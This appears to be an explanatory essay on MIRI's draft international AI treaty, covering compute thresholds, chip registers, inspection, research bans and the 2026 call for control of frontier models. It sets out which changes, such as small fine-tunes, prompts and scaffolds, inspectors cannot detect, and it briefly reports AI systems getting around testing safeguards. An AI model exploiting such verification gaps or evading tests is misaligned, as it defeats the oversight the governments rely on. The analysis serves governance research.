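A limit on computation can be checked because large amounts of it require a lot of hardware. The draft measures hardware in H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. In an efficient training run, one H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so *n* chips need

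$$t = \frac{C}{n \times 0.99 \times 10^{15}} \text{ seconds}$$

to complete a run of *C* FLOP.

| Size of run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 12 days |

Countries would have to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register of its clusters' locations, chip types and quantities, then update it at least every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips and continue to use them for permitted work.

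Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find the largest data centres easily from their size and power consumption, and probably those with around 10,000 chips too. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They set the threshold at 16 chips partly for that reason, and partly because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the banned level.

Inspectors would then check what the registered chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. With 2025 methods, training moves far more data between chips than answering users does, so a facility with slow connections between its chips can run existing models but can't do large-scale training.

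Most of this needs people on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since. If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off.

### Why the draft restricts research too

Limits on computation weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After *t* years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

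$$C_t = \frac{10^{24}}{3^{t}}$$

This reaches 10²² after about 4.2 years. Anyone could then train the banned model without asking for approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven on its own. An entirely different kind of AI might need far fewer chips.

The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The restrictions would probably cover AlphaEvolve's improved chip circuit, but probably not its faster kernel, because the rule on training methods covers only significant gains in capability or dramatic savings in computation.

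Research is harder to observe than a data centre. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

### What an inspector could see of each change

A large training run is the easiest change to detect, since it occupies many chips for days or weeks and produces heavy traffic between them.

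A small fine-tune gives inspectors much less to detect. SEAL's two rounds took about twelve hours on two chips, and a cluster that small is well below the registration threshold. In a registered data centre, a job like that could resemble ordinary use. The draft doesn't require inspectors to find such jobs, because training below 10²² FLOP needs neither approval nor monitoring.

Inspectors could see how busy the chips were in total, but not whether a model was computing for longer on each task. A model that spends a week on one problem probably looks much like one that serves thousands of customers. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

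Changes to prompts, memory and scaffolds alter text and code, and leave no distinct trace in how chips are used. SkillOpt's files were at most about 2,000 tokens long, and an agent that loads one runs on the same hardware as before. An inspector would have to read the company's files or test the agent to learn of the change. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't alter a model's parameters, and gives prompting as the example.

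Scher and colleagues recognize the risk that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better. Their technical body would watch for such methods and could then lower the training limits. But lower limits affect future models, and people could still use the method with the old one. The draft's commentary also extends the research ban to algorithms used at inference, which might cover a search method like LATS. That would be difficult to enforce, because far more people can write a scaffold than can train a frontier model.

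Another reason for the draft's light treatment of inference is that, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues write that a model able to automate a substantial part of AI development would require controls on inference as well. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research and development. By the drafters' own reasoning, the treaty may now need the more invasive controls they hoped to avoid.

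### Whether fewer chips would slow the other changes

A moratorium on new data centres would be simpler than this treaty but would leave a similar gap. Even some of its supporters accept that it would restrict only part of what makes AI capable. It would hold back the training of new models and, to some extent, limit the computation available for running them. But it would do almost nothing to stop people from writing better scaffolds, instructions and tests for existing models, or from redesigning websites and databases to make them easier for agents to use.

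The evidence for this includes the gains from scaffolds and skill files described earlier, and a search over prompts that at one time produced the top score on the ARC puzzles. Better ways of checking answers would help too. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

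$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 50%, a second attempt raises the success rate to 75% and at most doubles the cost. Still, the largest gains may come first. Supporters of this argument accept that years of such work might make a fixed model two or three times as capable, but not ten times.

Second attempts and trials of new prompts both use computation, which is a reason to expect a limit on chips to slow these changes too. This is a good argument about *using* improvements widely. LATS needed about 80 times as much computation per problem, so a fixed stock of chips could apply it to only an eightieth as many problems.

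The argument is weaker for *finding* improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, so a developer could repeat it more than 13,000 times for the price of a $300 million training run. A chip shortage that ruled out new frontier models would hardly delay such a search, and a single user with one dangerous goal may not need many chips to apply the result.

Inference is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, though the rate varies widely with the score chosen. Much of the fall comes from smaller models and better algorithms. The MIRI draft would restrict the research behind that progress, which a data-centre moratorium would leave alone, so the reply is stronger as a defence of the full treaty than of a moratorium.

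Cheap inference could also affect training. A developer can use a lot of computation to generate good answers with one model, train a better model of similar size on them, and repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this loop exist but can't tell from public data whether companies are running it. The draft treaty counts self-play as training but doesn't mention computation used to generate training examples in a separate step. The European Commission counts that computation for the largest models.

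*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that heavier use of inference after release could "potentially undermine" rules based on training computation. Heavier use could also reduce the need for power-intensive data centres, the kind inspectors can find most easily.

### A rule that rivals can check or one that covers more

The best argument for limiting a treaty to large training runs is that rival governments could check compliance. If the treaty also covered prompts, the United States could never confirm that nobody in China had rewritten one, and China would have the same problem. Each would have reason to suspect the other of cheating, and that suspicion could make the verifiable clauses fail too. Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they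 were hard to detect, as Scher and colleagues point out.

*We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls chips "the sole physical choke point in the AI supply chain" and argues that limiting hardware would also address open models. A rule on how a company trains or releases its own models can't restrict the use of copies that are already public.

One argument for a broad rule is that if governments restrict only large training runs, developers will put more effort into scaffolds, memory and longer computation, and large training runs will account for less and less of the progress. A text file that adds more than 20 points to an agent's scores makes the agent more capable, even though satellites can't detect the file.

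A broad rule is also easier to check from inside a company than from outside. Companies keep successive versions of their code, and products such as Anthropic's Managed Agents log changes to memory. A resident inspector could compare those records with test results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. A national government can also demand documents and punish people who falsify them.

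Such a rule still depends on complete records. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation and could publish little of its most informative evidence. Rival governments would probably allow each other's inspectors less access, so a broad rule looks much more workable as national law than as a treaty.

### The September 2026 call for control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by then, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). In the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders describe what AI could do for people, science and the economy. They also warn of serious risks and mention recent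 cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities.

*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the leaders want binding safety measures. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists mandatory testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution. None of these demands defines which changes count as improvements. Mandatory testing comes closest, but negotiators would still have to decide whether a tested model needs retesting after a fine-tune, a new scaffold or a year of accumulated notes.

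Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). *Finland's AI Safety Push* reports that on November 9, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in Paris to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents (Teige 2026). Whoever carries out that pledge will also have to decide when a model has changed enough to be tested again.
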